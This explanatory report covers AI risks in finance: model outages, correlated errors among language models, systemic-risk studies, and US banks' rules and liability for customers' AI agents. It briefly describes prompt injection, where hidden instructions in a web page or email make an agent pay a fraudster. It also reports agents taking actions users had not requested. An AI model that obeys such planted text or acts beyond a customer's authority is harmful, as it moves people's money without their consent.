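Model providers have had many short outages. The monitoring service IsDown counted 45 incidents at OpenAI in the 90 days to late October 2026 and classed one as major, according to IBTimes Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?*. The median incident lasted just under two hours. These figures don't give an availability rate, because many incidents affected only one feature or some users.

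The table lists some of the longer or more widespread outages in late 2026. Most durations come from the providers' status pages or from trackers that follow them.

| Date in 2026 | What failed | How long | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | ChatGPT and Codex | 34 minutes, then a second period of errors | Routing error |
| 3 September | Grok | About three and a half hours for some services | Outage at a data centre in Memphis |
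| 3 September | Several Claude models | Until 9:16 am Pacific time | Infrastructure problem |
| 11 November | OpenAI logins, sign-ups and some ChatGPT features | About 10 hours | None given |
| 23 November | Most Claude models | 1 hour 18 minutes | None given |
| 25 November | ChatGPT conversations and two related products | 4 hours 24 minutes | None given |

The longest of these, reported in IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT Down?*, mainly affected people trying to log in. It could have locked a bank's staff out of their chat assistant without stopping software that uses an API key to reach the model. Anthropic made a similar distinction on 2 March, when it said its apps were down but its business API was not, although its status page had mentioned trouble with some API functions.

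Customers who lost Fable 5 in June could switch to another Claude model. The November outage at Anthropic would have been harder to work around because it affected Fable, Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Mythos models together (IsAIDownNow, *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026*, 2026), so switching might not have helped.

A second provider is better protection, but it might not have been enough on 3 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Grok's owner, SpaceXAI, all had trouble on the same morning. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) says public information has not confirmed a common cause. The companies gave separate explanations, so the timing may have been a coincidence. But SpaceXAI apologised to "impacted compute partners", which suggests that other companies rely on its Memphis data centre. If one of a bank's two model providers rents capacity from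 the other, the bank is less protected than it appears from its contracts.

The company behind Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several providers, blamed the tool's problems that day on trouble at Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Google did not report a full outage of Gemini, but its developer service had problems with newly created API keys. A firm that already had a Google key could probably have switched to Gemini, but one that signed up that morning might not have been able to.

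The reports on these outages do not name a bank, insurer or airline whose service stopped, so the effect on finance and aviation is largely unknown.

### How much a second model helps

Suppose the bank's dispute-sorting process needs both a cloud service that works 99.9% of the time and a model that works 99.5% of the time. If their outages are independent, the process works 0.999 × 0.995 = 99.4% of the time, so it is down for about 52 hours a year.

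Suppose the bank adds a second model, also available 99.5% of the time, that can take over at once. Both models are down together only 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. The cloud is still down for 8.8 hours, so the total is about nine hours.

| Arrangement | Available | Down per year |
|---|---|---|
| One cloud, one model | 99.40% | About 52 hours |
| One cloud, two models | 99.90% | About 9 hours |
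| Two clouds, two models | 99.997% | About 14 minutes |

The second model removes more than 80% of the downtime. A third could remove at most another 13 minutes, because the cloud causes nearly all the rest. To reduce the cloud's share, the bank would need a second cloud that can run the whole process, including its data and connections to other systems. This usually costs far more than adding a model, which is why the UK has rules for overseeing the largest suppliers directly.

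An annual average is also a poor guide to any single outage. A customer that lost service for the whole of AWS's October event would have been down for 14.5 hours, about as much downtime as 99.9% availability allows in 20 months. The average counts an hour at three in the morning the same as an hour at the start of Delta's busiest weekend.

### What the calculation leaves out

The nine-hour figure assumes that the models fail independently. If the second model is also down during a tenth of the first model's downtime, both are down for more than four hours a year instead of 13 minutes, and that figure rises to about 13 hours.

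It also assumes the switch takes no time. At 99.5% availability, a model is down for about 44 hours a year, which might mean 22 outages of two hours each. If the bank needs 15 minutes to notice each outage and switch, it loses another five and a half hours a year. An automatic switch would be faster, but it could also move work unnecessarily after a few slow responses.

A bigger omission is that other firms will be switching at the same time. Suppose the backup provider normally receives 1,000 requests a second and can handle 1,200. If the failed provider's customers send another 500, the backup provider has to turn away 300 of the 1,500 requests, or one in five, including some from its long-standing customers.

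Software often resends a request that fails. If every rejected request is resent a second later, the provider then receives 1,800 requests and has to reject 600. The backlog keeps growing until the software stops retrying or the provider limits what it accepts, much as AWS's engineers had to do in October.

If a fifth of the bank's requests fail throughout the first model's 44 hours of downtime, the loss equals almost nine hours of full outage, enough to double the nine-hour total. The bank could pay the backup provider to reserve capacity and could also send it a small share of disputes every day. The daily traffic would show that the connection works, but not that the provider could handle the bank's full load during a rush.

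No public evidence shows that firms switching models have overwhelmed a healthy provider. The March outage at Anthropic may have been caused by a surge in demand. IBTimes Singapore's *Claude Back Online After Outage* reported that the company said it was facing "unprecedented demand" after Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. However, the new users were consumers rather than banks moving their work, and Anthropic did not give a technical cause.

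People are the other fallback, but they get out of practice. The bank in the earlier example kept only ten people who could sort disputes by hand. At their old pace of 50 each per day, they would sort 500 of the 2,000 disputes that arrive on the day of an outage. If they have not done the work for a year and the rules have changed, they may sort only 30 each, or 300 in total, and make more mistakes.

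The bank can find this out in advance by switching the model off for one scheduled morning every few months. After its October outage, AWS similarly said it would build tests of the recovery process that its engineers had lacked a procedure for.

### When the model keeps answering, but worse

A model can also fail less visibly than in an outage. It can keep answering on time and in the right format while more of its answers are wrong, perhaps because the provider has changed it or because the bank's customers have changed. *The AI Resilience Gap* calls this silent degradation and compares it to "grey failure", an engineering term for a component that is partly working. Monitoring that checks only whether the service responds will miss this.

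AWS had a small example of this during its own outage in October. It had designed its customer support site to bypass an account information system if that system did not respond. The system responded with invalid data, so the site did not bypass it and blocked customers who should have had access.

A two-hour outage in an eight-hour working day delays 500 disputes, which the bank can identify and sort later. If the model's error rate instead rises from 2% to 5% and nobody notices for 30 working days, the model sorts 60,000 disputes and gets about 1,800 more of them wrong. The bank does not know which ones, and rechecking all 60,000 would take 1,200 person-days at 50 disputes per person per day. The availability calculation would still count the model as working for the whole period.

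Regular sampling would catch the problem much sooner. If staff check 100 random disputes a day, they should find about two errors a day at the old rate and five at the new one. A single day with five errors would be weak evidence, because five or more would occur by chance on about one day in 20 at the old rate. After five days, though, they would expect about 25 errors instead of ten, and a total that high would be very unlikely at the old rate. By then the model would have made about 300 extra mistakes, a sixth of the number it would make in 30 days.

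The bank also has to decide how to act on the result. UK financial firms already set limits on how long an important service may be disrupted, but *The AI Resilience Gap* argues that a limit measured only in hours misses this kind of failure. It proposes that firms decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they treat the service as failed. For the dispute sorter, the bank might switch to its second model after more than 20 errors in a week's sample. The switch helps only if the second model does not misjudge the same disputes.

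## When many firms' models make the same mistakes

Mistakes that models share can undermine one bank's fallback, but they also matter across an industry. If ten lenders' models make different mistakes, an applicant whom one lender wrongly turns down can try another, but if the models make the same mistake, all ten may turn her down. Researchers call errors correlated when several systems get the same cases wrong more often than coincidence would explain.

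### Why a better tool can leave everyone worse off

Sharing a tool can leave firms worse off even if it never breaks down and is more accurate than what each had before. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a model of two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. ("Monoculture" is a farming term for growing a single crop, which one disease can destroy.) Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a more accurate ranking from a vendor, which gives every customer the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available on its list.

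Suppose two banks are choosing among two strong candidates and one weak one. Each bank's own evaluator ranks the weak candidate first 20% of the time, second 30% and last 50%. The vendor's list ranks him second or last, each half the time. The strong candidates fill the other places in random order. The table shows a bank's chance of hiring the weak candidate.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the vendor's list |
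|---|---|---|
| Bank uses its own evaluator | 24% | 27.5% |
| Bank uses the vendor's list | 10% | 25% |

Each bank is better off using the vendor's list, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each has a 25% chance of hiring the weak candidate, compared with 24% if both had kept their own evaluators. The bank that hires second does worse because its rival has already hired the first candidate on the list. It has to take the second, who is the weak candidate half the time. Its own evaluator, though less accurate, would choose him over the remaining strong candidate only 35% of the time.

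Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm creates this trap if two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. The other is that the firm that hires second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking.

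To see why the trap exists, suppose the vendor's list is just accurate enough that a bank whose rival uses it does equally well with the list or with its own, weaker evaluator. A bank that uses its own evaluator does better when its rival does too, so both banks were better off before the vendor arrived. If the list then becomes slightly more accurate, using it is the better choice for each bank, but both remain worse off than they were before the vendor arrived.

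The trap disappears if the shared tool is much better. If the vendor's list ranked the weak candidate last 60% of the time, each bank's chance of hiring him would fall to 20% when both used it. The loss is also limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) extends the model to any number of firms and rankings. It proves that when every firm chooses its ranking in its own interest, the people hired are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. The proof assumes that each ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, and without that assumption the loss has no limit.

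The model applies best where firms compete for the same scarce thing, such as traders buying the same shares. It hardly applies to two banks that each sort their own customers' disputes, since neither bank's choice takes anything from the other. Those banks could still make the same mistakes, even if they use different AI models.

### How often language models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often pairs of models make the same mistake, using the answers hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, it counts how often they chose the same wrong answer.

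| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions for 1,800 pairs of CV and job, and rated 450 of those pairs themselves for comparison. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between the errors was about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Part of this correlation may come from the researchers' own ratings, because if they rated a CV unusually harshly, every model would seem to have overrated it.

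Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about seven percentage points on HuggingFace and two on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added almost eight points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. This complicates a bank's choice of a fallback model, because the two best models on the market may be among the most likely to make the same mistakes.

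Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because people who write exams try to make wrong answers tempting, and an option that fools one model may fool another for the same reason. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that raw agreement depends on the available answers and how strongly the wrong ones attract models. Models also favour certain positions in a list of options, so *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) rejects a flat one-in-three baseline. Its exploratory test of 46 science questions still found some overlap between companies, with all four models getting six questions wrong.

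Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right about 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. A majority vote of the three was right 93% of the time, barely better than the average single model. It would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent.

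Errors by models from different providers were about as correlated as errors by three of Google's Gemini models. The cause is unclear. The models may have learned from much of the same text. Some of the test answers may also be wrong, in which case every good model would be marked wrong on those cases. Hossain and colleagues trained three smaller models with reinforcement learning to test whether it was a cause. The models' errors became slightly less correlated, so reinforcement learning alone probably does not explain the pattern.

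Predicting events is closer to a trader's work than answering exam questions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77. Part of this correlation comes from surprises nobody could have foreseen. If two forecasters each give an event a 60% chance and it does not happen, both are off by 60 points, even if 60% was the right estimate.

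All three models overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so traders who consulted different models would tend to err in the same direction. Spiro also looked for signs that people had started to copy the models, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. Human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but mostly because they moved towards the true outcomes. The remaining effect was too small to distinguish from chance, though the study had only a 23% probability of detecting an effect of that size.

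### What shared errors do to a checker

Many firms would like one model to check another's work. Suppose one model reads 1,000 loan files and decides whether each applicant meets the lender's rules, and a second model checks those decisions. Each model gets 10% of the files wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of the files, so 10 errors get past the checker. If the checker errs on half of the files that the first model got wrong, 50 errors get past it.

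The second case is realistic because it corresponds to an error correlation of 0.44, the average that Hossain and colleagues found across the six frontier models they tested. Models may share more or fewer errors on loan files than on the study's test questions.

A checker that shares the first model's errors would also look better, because the two models would disagree less often. With independent errors, they disagree on 180 files, 90 where only the first model is wrong and 90 where only the checker is. With shared errors, they disagree on just 100. A manager who sees agreement rise from 82% to 90% might conclude that the system has improved, even though five times as many errors are getting through. To detect these errors, the lender needs people to check some of the files on which the models agree.

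Choosing a less similar checker can catch more errors, but it can also raise more false alarms. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, small open-weight models had an error correlation of only 0.07 with frontier models, but were right about 66% of the time. At those rates, if a frontier model made errors on 80 of 1,000 files, a small checker would miss about 36 of them, compared with about 48 for a checker as accurate as the frontier model. The small checker would also raise roughly 300 false alarms, compared with about 30. A lender with enough reviewers might accept that for large loans, but probably not for every credit card application.

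Shared errors can also distort the tests a bank runs before replacing a model. Suppose the bank asks ten models to judge whether the old or new version did better on 100 cases. That gives 1,000 votes, but treating them as independent evidence exaggerates how much the bank knows. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 cases from one category of test. In 28% of the sets, counting every vote separately produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each case once.

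### Ten lenders and one applicant

What happens to customers depends a lot on how many firms make the same mistake. Suppose 100,000 creditworthy people each apply to the same ten lenders, and each lender wrongly rejects 10% of them. The lenders make the same total number of mistakes in every row of the table, an average of one wrongful rejection per applicant.

| How the lenders' errors overlap | Two given lenders both reject | All ten reject | People all ten reject |
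|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all beyond coincidence | 1% | 1 in 10 billion | Almost certainly none |
| Some applicants are hard for every model | 5% | About 1 in 350 | About 280 |
| Every model rejects the same small group | 5% | About 1 in 21 | About 4,700 |
| Completely | 10% | 1 in 10 | 10,000 |

In the second row, a tenth of the applicants are hard to assess, perhaps because they have irregular incomes, and each lender wrongly rejects 70% of them but only about 3% of everyone else. In the third row, every lender wrongly rejects the same 4.7% of applicants, and their other errors are independent. Any two lenders are equally likely to wrongly reject the same applicant in both cases, yet about 17 times as many people are wrongly rejected by every lender in the third row. Most of these studies compare models in pairs, which can't show how many customers would be shut out of a whole market.

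Kim and colleagues simulated something similar with their CV ratings. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants on its model's list. If 20 firms picked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75^20). When the firms used randomly chosen language models instead, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so the gap is an upper limit on the harm.

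The number of people shut out also depends on whether places are limited. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing changes which ten. If each firm instead accepts everyone above a fixed score, separate algorithms give an applicant more chances to get in. Lending is often closer to this case, since a bank can usually approve another sound loan without rejecting someone else. Shared errors in lending could therefore reduce how many people get credit as well as change who gets it.

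### What the models of systemic risk assume

A mistake in a widely used model can also hurt many firms at once. In *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, Blier-Wong (2026) warns that insurers that reuse the same models will depend on the same predictions. One use he describes is judging a roof's condition from a photograph. If a widely used model mistakes one kind of worn roof for a sound one, several insurers may charge too little to cover the same houses. They might not notice until a hailstorm damages those roofs and they all receive claims at about the same time.

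Several papers from 2026 try to describe such events mathematically. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, consider a large group of AI agents built on one model. Their central result is that adding more agents does not dilute a fault in the shared model. Nagaraj and Lee are economists at the US Federal Reserve, but they write in their own names and call the paper preliminary.

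Suppose 100 agents each fail on one day in 100. If their failures are independent, an average of one agent fails each day, and six or more fail on the same day only about once every five years. If every failure comes from a model they all share, the average is still one a day, but all 100 fail together on three or four days a year. With 10,000 agents, the share failing on any day would stay very close to 1% if failures were independent, but a shared fault would still make all 10,000 fail at once.

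Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that monitoring cannot remove the risk of irreversible harm, so firms would have to limit their dependence on any one model in advance. That follows from their assumption that a review can't stop an irreversible action before it happens. The assumption fits a trade that an agent executes in milliseconds better than it fits a large payment that a bank could hold for an hour. They call their numbers illustrative and say that fitting the theory to real data is still an open problem.

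In financial markets, firms can cause trouble by acting alike, which is called herding, even when their models are right. If bad news justifies a fall in a share price from £100 to £95, but 50 funds' models all recommend selling within a minute, the price may briefly drop to £88. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) adds a feedback loop, in which firms retrain their models on prices that the models' earlier trades have moved, so the effect of a shared mistake can carry over into the next round of predictions.

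If each pound of loss leads to a further *r* pounds through this loop, the total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which gives a multiplier of 1/(1 − *r*). Meng and Chen estimate that *r* lies between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes losses in extreme events 18% to 54% larger. In their model, *r* grows with the share of institutions using AI, the similarity of the AI signals and the strength of the feedback. Without feedback, similar signals make prices more volatile but don't increase the multiplier.

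The estimates use the quarterly holdings that 10,957 investment managers reported to the US securities regulator between 2013 and 2024, but those filings do not record which software chose the shares. Meng and Chen inferred from converging portfolios that about 70% of institutions used AI, but portfolios can converge for other reasons, such as the popularity of the same large technology companies. One step in the theory is also hard to follow, because the paper describes markets as becoming shallower as AI spreads, while in its equations each trade moves the price less, which normally means a deeper market. The range of 18% to 54% is best read as an output of the model under these assumptions.

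In *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026), Leytes, who works for NICE Actimize, a company that sells software to banks, simulated an attack on an AI vendor. His artificial financial system has 60 vendors and 220 banks, and the most connected vendor serves 194 of the banks. The attack can spread from one vendor to any other that serves the same bank. It also disrupts banks, whose losses then pass to banks they owe money to or trade with.

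In Leytes's simulation, attacks on the most critical vendors caused average losses about 8.3 times those from attacks on mid-ranked vendors, although the top vendors' criticality scores were only about 3.1 times higher. Losses grew faster than criticality because a well-connected vendor affects many banks, which then affect each other. The simulation treats a vendor that stops working and one that gives corrupted answers as the same kind of problem, even though a bank would notice them at very different speeds. Leytes invented the vendor and bank data and says none of his figures is a forecast for a real institution.

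These papers describe plausible mechanisms, and the agent example shows why a regulator should care about more than each firm's average error rate. The papers don't measure how likely a shared AI mistake is to cause a crisis.

### The case for sharing a model

Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on monoculture, now thinks critics have overstated its dangers. He and Hedden argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it assumes that separate decision-makers err independently, when people share mistakes too. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent, so an applicant can face the same prejudice at ten firms that have never used AI.

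A shared model may also make fewer mistakes. Suppose the ten lenders replace their own models, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of creditworthy applicants, with one that wrongly rejects 4%. If 100,000 creditworthy people each apply to all ten lenders, the number of wrongful rejections falls from 100,000 to 40,000, but all ten lenders now reject the same 4,000 people. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to be refused by every lender than by one. A regulator might reasonably require a human review for anyone the shared model rejects.

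Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their simulated job market. The firms hired the best candidates when each used one of five recent models from different developers. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of models chosen at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. Candidates who found jobs also got their first choice more often when firms agreed with each other, because those who received offers tended to receive several.

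Correcting a shared model can help every firm at once. If the model misreads payslips from a particular employer, the provider can fix the problem for all ten lenders, whereas ten separate models might need ten investigations. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect when outcomes depend on a single ranking. But a bad update can also harm many firms at once, as CrowdStrike's did, so the benefit depends on the provider testing each change and releasing it gradually.

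Firms can also use the same model differently. One lender may give it three years of bank statements while another gives it only a credit report, or one may have a person review every rejection. Evidence is mixed on whether different instructions reduce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues had five small models judge answers in two ways, by choosing between them directly and by scoring each one first. A model's errors under the two methods were less correlated than the errors of different models on one set of questions, but more correlated on another. Neither test included a real firm's data or controls, which might make firms' results differ more.

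Hedden and Raghavan's preferred solution is to combine several algorithms into one. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of many independent assessments hired the best people. Firms that kept separate assessments did almost as well, and firms that shared a single assessment did worst. Lenders would struggle to copy this, since each would have to give its rivals information it had paid to collect.

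The objection Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously concerns learning. A lender finds out whether someone would have repaid only if it makes the loan. If every lender's model rates self-employed cleaners as risky, nobody lends to them, and lenders never find out if the models are wrong. With separate models, one lender might lend to the cleaners and discover that they repay. In a simulation of repeated choices between two options, Hedden and Raghavan found that groups that learned separately were more likely to identify the better option than one group that shared all its information.

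### How to measure shared errors in real firms

The most direct test would be to give many firms the same cases. A regulator could send ten lenders 1,000 anonymised loan files with known outcomes and ask each to run them through its full process, including its own instructions, rules and staff. If every lender got 10% wrong, two lenders with independent errors would share about ten mistakes. Fifty shared mistakes would be clear evidence that their errors were correlated. The regulator could also count the applicants whom all ten lenders wrongly rejected, which comparing lenders in pairs would not show.

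Lenders' mistakes would overlap somewhat even without AI, because some files are hard for anyone. The test would need a comparison group, such as experienced loan officers or the lenders' older credit-scoring models. It would also need files from people whom most lenders had turned down but at least one had accepted, since shared mistakes would do the most harm in those cases.

Model updates offer another way to trace errors to a shared model. If a provider changes a model and error rates rise the same week at 12 of its customers, but not at firms that use other providers, the shared model is the likely cause. Detecting this would require dated error records from many firms and the exact model version that handled each case. In markets, researchers would need the same information about trades. Meng and Chen compared how widely returns varied within groups of institutions in calm and stressed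 periods. The spread hardly changed among institutions they classed as AI users but grew by about 40% among the others. The same test would be much more convincing with records of which model each fund used.

Airlines could run a version of the loan test with maintenance records. They could give several models the same technicians' notes and count how often each model's summaries leave out a restriction on where the aircraft may fly. If two airlines' models left out the same restriction, neither airline could rely on the other's system as a check.

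## Who answers for an agent's actions

When an agent makes a costly mistake, the customer, the bank or airline, or the company that supplied the agent has to bear the loss. In October 2026, several large American financial firms settled who is responsible, at least formally, for agents that customers bring with them. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the brokerage Charles Schwab barred outside agents from acting in customers' accounts. Wells Fargo wrote terms that made customers responsible for what such agents do.

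### What the banks decided

The immediate trigger appears to have been Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which launched in September, according to National Law Review (2026). Muse can browse the web, fill in forms and buy things, and customers who give it their bank passwords can ask it to pay bills or move their savings. On 13 October, Jamie Dimon told analysts that JPMorgan would not let "just any outside agent" into the bank. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," he said, according to ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026).

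Schwab and Citigroup made their positions public three days later. The table shows where the four firms stood by late November.

| Firm | Agent that uses the customer's password | Read-only access to account data | Losses if a customer lets an agent in |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Barred | Yes, through companies such as Plaid | Customer bears them |
| Citigroup | Barred | Limited | Customer bears them |
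| Charles Schwab | Blocked if it tries to move money | New connections in development | No terms reported |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed, but the bank may block it | Yes | Customer bears them |

Wells Fargo's online access terms took effect on 24 November. They allow the bank to treat an agent's requests as if they came directly from the customer, according to its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). In the full terms, the bank also disclaims any duty to monitor what agents do.

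Some banks that banned agents soon began shifting the risk to customers as well, because they still wanted a rule for agents they failed to detect. JPMorgan changed its terms on 27 October so that customers who give an outside AI access despite the ban accept all the losses, even from actions they did not intend, according to the Swedish news site Realtid's *Bankerna*. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reported that Citigroup, PNC and Citizens added similar terms in November.

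### What a bank sees when an agent logs in

Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay her electricity bill. She gives it her username and password, then the security code the bank texts her. Because the password and code are correct, the bank's system gives the agent access to her account.

When a customer gives an agent her bank password so it can pay a bill, the agent can also add a new payee, change her address or empty her savings, because it has all her permissions and no limits of its own. The bank records all of these actions as hers. If $2,000 disappears, the bank may be unable to tell whether she sent it, the agent sent it, or a thief sent it using a password stolen from the agent's provider.

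Banks can recognise some agents. Schwab said it blocks unauthorised attempts to move clients' money 10 to 20 times a week, but that figure covers only the attempts it spotted.

### Narrower kinds of access

An agent with read-only access to a customer's bank account can analyse her spending but can't send money, which removes the most direct danger. The customer authorises the bank to share her balances and transactions through an intermediary such as Plaid. The agent could still leak her data or wrongly tell her that she can afford a holiday.

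A bank could also let an agent act within limits by issuing a token, a digital key that grants only the permissions the customer has chosen and that the bank can cancel without changing her password. For example, a customer with $12,000 in her account might let her agent pay three named companies up to $500 a month in total. A malfunctioning agent could then misdirect at most $500 a month instead of the whole balance.

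Companies already give employees this kind of authority. According to ABC Money, Theo Wasserberg of Embat, a financial software firm, described corporate mandates, with their spending limits, dual approvals and records of who authorised what, as a blueprint for agents. Banks also have some of these controls for personal accounts. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) lets a customer appoint another person as a delegate, who gets a separate username and password and either "View Only" or "View and Transact" access. Dual approval would be a bigger change, because the agreement waives any two-signature requirement for electronic transfers.

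Limits reduce the possible loss but don't determine who pays for it. Under Wells Fargo's May terms, customers were already responsible for everything a human delegate did, including transactions the customers "did not want or intend", except where the law provides otherwise.

A token would also make it easier to establish when an agent's permission ended. Wells Fargo's new terms require customers to withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof and show it on request. According to Realtid, a spokesperson told American Banker that the bank can't always see when customers grant or withdraw permission, because they can do so outside its systems. If the bank had issued the token, it would have its own record of the cancellation.

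Some firms are building ways to identify agents or control their access. David Sacks, the presidential adviser who defended the June order against Anthropic, pointed to American Express, whose customers can grant, limit and revoke Muse's access through an authorised connection, according to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026). He called read-only access a sensible interim step and said banks should be cautious about full access with a customer's password. Meta says it is developing Poppy, a protocol that tells a company when an agent is acting for a customer. Poppy would help banks identify agents, but banks would still need to set limits on them.

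### Security and deposits

There are strong security reasons not to share passwords with an agent. The agent's provider may store the passwords, which makes it a target for hackers, and criminals can build fake agents to collect them. Criminals can also get a genuine agent to send them money by hiding instructions in a web page or an email, which is called prompt injection.

In late October, Axios reported that US banks had found traces of AI agents in some accounts. Many seemed to have valid passwords, but others appeared to have entered without permission, The Blaze reported. Some tried to take actions that their users had apparently not requested, according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*. Sacks replied that most of this was customers sharing passwords and "in no way cyberattacks". Axios relied on people familiar with the matter, and neither The Blaze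 nor Business Today says how much money customers lost.

Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents could automatically move money from checking accounts that pay about 0.1% into alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. A customer with $10,000 would earn an extra $320 to $490 a year. Most people don't bother to move their money, but an agent could do it every night. One estimate in National Law Review put the potential cost to banks at $47 billion a year, roughly what they would lose by paying those higher rates on $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion of deposits.

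The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) reports that JPMorgan has begun piloting its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to earn more interest. The bank evidently considers the task safe enough for software. It can reasonably say that the task is safer when it controls the tool, but that control also helps it keep the deposit.

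An earlier dispute also involved both security and money. In 2025, JPMorgan objected to the volume of data requests from Plaid and similar companies, saying that only 13% of the requests came from customers making transactions. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* reported that the dispute with Plaid ended with a paid access agreement. According to NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan's AI Restrictions Explained*, JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, presented agents as an extension of the competition banks already face for deposits and from financial technology firms.

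The banks' motives will be easier to judge once a safer channel exists. A bank that cares mainly about security could let outside agents make small transfers through that channel. If a bank allowed bill payments but blocked transfers to a competitor's savings account, it would more likely be protecting its deposits. JPMorgan has said it is committed to secure connections for agents but has set no date.

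Federal rules may also limit the banks' freedom to choose. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) required banks to share account data, free of charge, with third parties that customers had authorised. A court blocked enforcement, and in August 2026 the CFPB sent a revised proposal to the White House for review. The open questions include whether banks may charge fees and who can act as a customer's representative. The 2024 rule was about data, so an agent that qualified as a representative might still get read-only access.

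### How far banks can shift the loss

US law limits the banks' terms. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rule, Regulation E, protect personal accounts against unauthorised transfers. If a customer promptly reports that someone has stolen access to her account, she loses at most $50, according to the CFPB's *Banks’ responsibility for scams*.

A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer makes it without actual authority and she receives no benefit. But if she gave that person her card, password or other means of access, the transfer counts as authorised unless she had already told the bank that the person was no longer allowed to make transfers (CFPB, *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, 2021). The table applies these rules to agents. It isn't based on any court ruling, so the outcomes are only probable.

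| What happens | Probable result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The agent pays $900 instead of $90 | Authorised, so the customer bears the loss |
| The agent keeps paying after the customer has told the bank to stop accepting its transfers | Unauthorised |
| A hacker steals the password from the agent's provider and uses it | Unauthorised |
| A fake agent tricks the customer into giving it her password | Unauthorised |
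| Hidden text on a web page makes a genuine agent pay a fraudster | Unclear |

The banks' terms mostly restate existing law on an agent's ordinary mistakes. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's alert, says the law presumes that a transfer is authorised even when the agent goes beyond what the customer intended.

Terms that go further may not be enforceable. Realtid, citing TechCrunch, reported that Citigroup's terms make customers bear the damage even if the AI tool leaks their passwords or someone hacks it. The CFPB's examples of unauthorised transfers include a very similar case, in which a hacker steals a customer's account details from the computers of a company she shared them with. The act also bars any agreement from waiving a customer's rights under it. The CFPB adds that a customer's negligence, such as writing her PIN on her card, cannot increase her liability.

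Wells Fargo's demand for proof could cause a similar conflict. The exception ends when the customer notifies the bank, and the CFPB's explanation doesn't mention proof that she also told the agent to stop. A bank may ask for such proof, but it can't delay its investigation until she provides it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that she told an agent to stop but it carries on. The customer probably bears the loss from the later payments unless she also told the bank, in which case they are probably unauthorised.

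Prompt injection is harder to classify. The customer gave the agent her password willingly, which suggests that the payment was authorised, but a criminal caused it. She is in a similar position to someone who sends money to a scammer herself. In a statement for the Consumer Federation of America, Rust (2026) called the act's protection for scam victims "at best thin".

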